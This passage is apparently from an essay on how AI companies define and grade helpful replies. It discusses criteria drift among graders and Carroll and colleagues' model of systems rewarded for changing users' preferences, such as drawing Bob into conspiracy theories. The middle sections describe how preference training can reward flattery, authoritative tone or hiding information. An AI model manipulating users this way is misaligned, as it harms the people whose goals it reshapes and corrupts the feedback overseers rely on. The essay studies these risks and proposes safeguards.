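One response is to give the judges instructions on interpretation, as lawyers do for statutes. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared models told to apply rules broadly, told to apply them narrowly, or given no instruction, in scenarios where the broad and narrow readings gave opposite verdicts. Without instruction, most models leaned towards the broad reading, though this varied with the model and the rule. Instructions on interpretation reduced disagreement among a panel of judges.

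But judges can agree more without interpreting a rule better. Suppose a rule forbids the assistant to "encourage users to damage their relationships". A broad reading might forbid any help with the angry letter, while a narrow one might forbid only urging the man to send it. If the company tells every judge to read the rule narrowly, they may all agree that the help was allowed, and if it tells them to read it broadly, they may all agree that it wasn't. Either instruction could produce agreement, so the company needs some other reason to choose between them.

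*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) distinguishes between one reader being unable to decide whether a rule covers a case and several readers each being certain but giving different answers. A disagreement score can mix the two together. The letter may be in *U* for an experienced member of staff who can't decide about it. But if ten members of staff are certain and split evenly, they may each have a settled concept of helpfulness, and the company has to choose between those concepts.

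### Criteria that change during grading

Writing the criteria carefully before looking at any outputs doesn't solve the problem. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) studied people using EvalGen, a tool that helps them create criteria and automatic checks for a language model's outputs. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs people happened to see, so they could not have written them all down beforehand.

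Later work treats this kind of revision as normal. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), people revise a constitution whenever they find a wrong classification or a question it doesn't clearly answer. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and concluded that value alignment is an ongoing process. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and argues that asking people what they prefer is itself an intervention. It cites the finding that people like a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate, though the two descriptions are equivalent.

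None of this work directly tests Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira's finding. McKinlay and colleagues' search for papers ended in November 2023, before their study appeared, and Kanwal and Tran's paper is theoretical.

Criteria drift could also have several causes. A grader who sees an invented quotation and adds "don't invent quotations" has probably written down something she already wanted. A grader who sees a reply that mentions the brother's point of view, and decides that good replies should do so, may be settling a case in *U*. A grader who becomes stricter as bad replies become rarer may be broadening what she counts as bad, as Levari and colleagues' students broadened what they counted as blue when blue dots became rarer. As with the parents visiting schools, researchers could learn more by showing graders the same outputs in different orders and checking whether they end up with the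 same criteria.

### When the system can change the goal

Outputs can change a grader's criteria even when nobody designed them to. But an AI system might also learn that it can score well by changing people's goals. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a variable θ that can change over time depending on what the system does. θ includes a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and anything else that affects how they judge the system's actions.

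In their example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Showing him a theory is worth −100 by his original standard and 100 by his new one. Suppose that leaving him alone would be worth 0. The value of showing him three theories in a row then depends on which Bob is the judge:

| Judge | Value of the three theories |
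|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Judging by the initial goal gives the right answer here, but if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist and later lost interest, the system would try to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They also describe Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. A system that judges by this initial goal would encourage him to write, and would keep encouraging him after he became a poet and hated it.

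If the system's objective is to satisfy the goal people end up with, it has an incentive to make them easy to please. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human preferences resembles this, because people compare replies after reading them, when the replies may already have influenced their judgement. A model can then score better by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

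Even if each moment is judged by the goal Bob has at the time, the system can gain by changing his goal, because his later approval can outweigh his early objections. With only two theories, the loss and the gain cancel out, but with three or more, converting him is worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that if people would be more satisfied on average after the change, the system will have an incentive to cause it, provided it plans far enough ahead. Training a recommendation system to maximise clicks over time comes close to judging each moment this way.

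A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, which a system that plans further ahead may avoid because it loses the user's trust.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each either allowed influence that people might object to or was too cautious to be much use. The most cautious one doesn't require anyone to choose which version of Bob counts. It allows a plan only if every version of the person that might come to exist would judge it at least as good as inaction. Among those plans, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, the only plan it allows is to leave him alone.

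### Influence that people want

A rule against all influence would also prevent teaching. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people use educational assistants and therapy chatbots in order to change. Suppose a child hates her first piano lesson and loves the later ones. We could give her the same numbers as Bob, −100 and then 100. We couldn't tell from the numbers that the piano teacher did her good and the conspiracy theories did Bob harm.

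We therefore need to know things that the numbers don't measure, such as whether the change depended on false beliefs, whether the person could have stopped, and whether she had wanted to change in this way. The last question fits Callard's account of aspiration, in which a learner starts out wanting to become someone who values what she is learning. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this kind of preference to their reward functions, which can't directly express how a person wants her own preferences to change.

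Kanwal and Tran propose that alignment should focus mainly on how people's preferences develop. In their view, a system should help people's values stay coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and people should endorse the results on reflection. These criteria are a better way to judge the piano lessons than asking whether the child's preferences changed. But a convert to a conspiracy theory may also endorse his new views on reflection and think he is better informed than ever. Somebody has to decide whether he is, which gives them considerable power over what other people come to want.

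Evidence from advertising gives some reason to doubt that AI systems are very good at influencing people. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, draws on the writer Tim Hwang's case that most targeted advertising doesn't work. In a 2009 study, about 8% of users accounted for 85% of clicks on advertisements, and a 2013 study of more than a million customers found little or no effect on people aged 20 to 40. Attempts at influence don't always succeed, but ignoring an advert is quite different from having a long private conversation with an assistant that replies to your objections. White still thinks automated influence can be harmful, but he explains the harm through value capture rather than a loss of control.

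Carroll and colleagues' examples show that an objective can reward unwanted influence, but not how often real systems exert it. A developer can take precautions without knowing the exact rate, though the rate affects how much those precautions are worth.

### Precautions and their costs

A company that adopts a new definition of a helpful reply can keep scoring its models by the old one too. If a new model does better on the new measure but worse on the old one, someone should have to explain why. Neth discusses the similar idea of requiring a system to do well on several proxies at once, and warns that all of them may miss the same unmeasured feature. Keeping the old measure costs money, and it may preserve the mistake the company was trying to correct. A model that stops flattering people should lose some thumbs-up ratings, so the company should investigate a fall in the old score but not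 reject the model for that alone.

The system being optimised shouldn't make the final decision on the definition it is judged by, but it could help find unclear passages. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, models from different companies judge the same conversations, because models from one family may agree only because they share biases. When the models disagree, an AI tool finds the passage responsible and drafts a revision, which a person can accept, reject or redirect.

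This saves a lot of work, since the AI also checks each revision against hundreds of lines of existing rules. But a person who approves whatever she is given has little real control. The company could sometimes give two groups of reviewers opposite drafts. If each group accepts its draft, the drafts effectively determine the decision. The system's developers should also choose which examples the reviewers see and in what order, even though this slows the process.

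It helps to have some judges who haven't used the assistant. If regular users love its replies and newcomers find them fawning, the users' standards may have moved towards the assistant's behaviour. But the newcomers could also be wrong, just as someone who has never heard jazz is a poor judge of what a student has gained from ten years of listening to it. A gap between the two groups is a reason to find out how the regular users changed, which takes longer than collecting ratings.

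A company can also decide before a launch what would make it stop, and release the model slowly enough that it can still do so. For the April update, the company could have agreed beforehand to delay if expert testers were uneasy, regardless of the ratings. False alarms will delay some good models, and a slow release will still miss harms that take longer to appear than the company is willing to wait.

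When an assistant is supposed to change its user, as a tutor is, the user can say beforehand what kind of change she wants, and the assistant can check with her again as she learns. She may not be able to describe a value she doesn't have yet, so her instructions will sometimes be vague or wrong. The assistant may hold her to the goals she had as a beginner if it follows them too strictly, but if it interprets them too loosely, it can treat almost any change as one she agreed to.

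Finally, a company should record when it has settled a case in *U*. Suppose it decides that the assistant should help the man with his letter but also tell him how his brother might react. It can present this as a choice and give its reasons, instead of claiming that "helpful" always meant this. Staff who later want to reopen the question will know that they aren't overturning a clear case. But the rule will be harder to defend to users who would have chosen differently, because the company has admitted that another answer might have been just as good.
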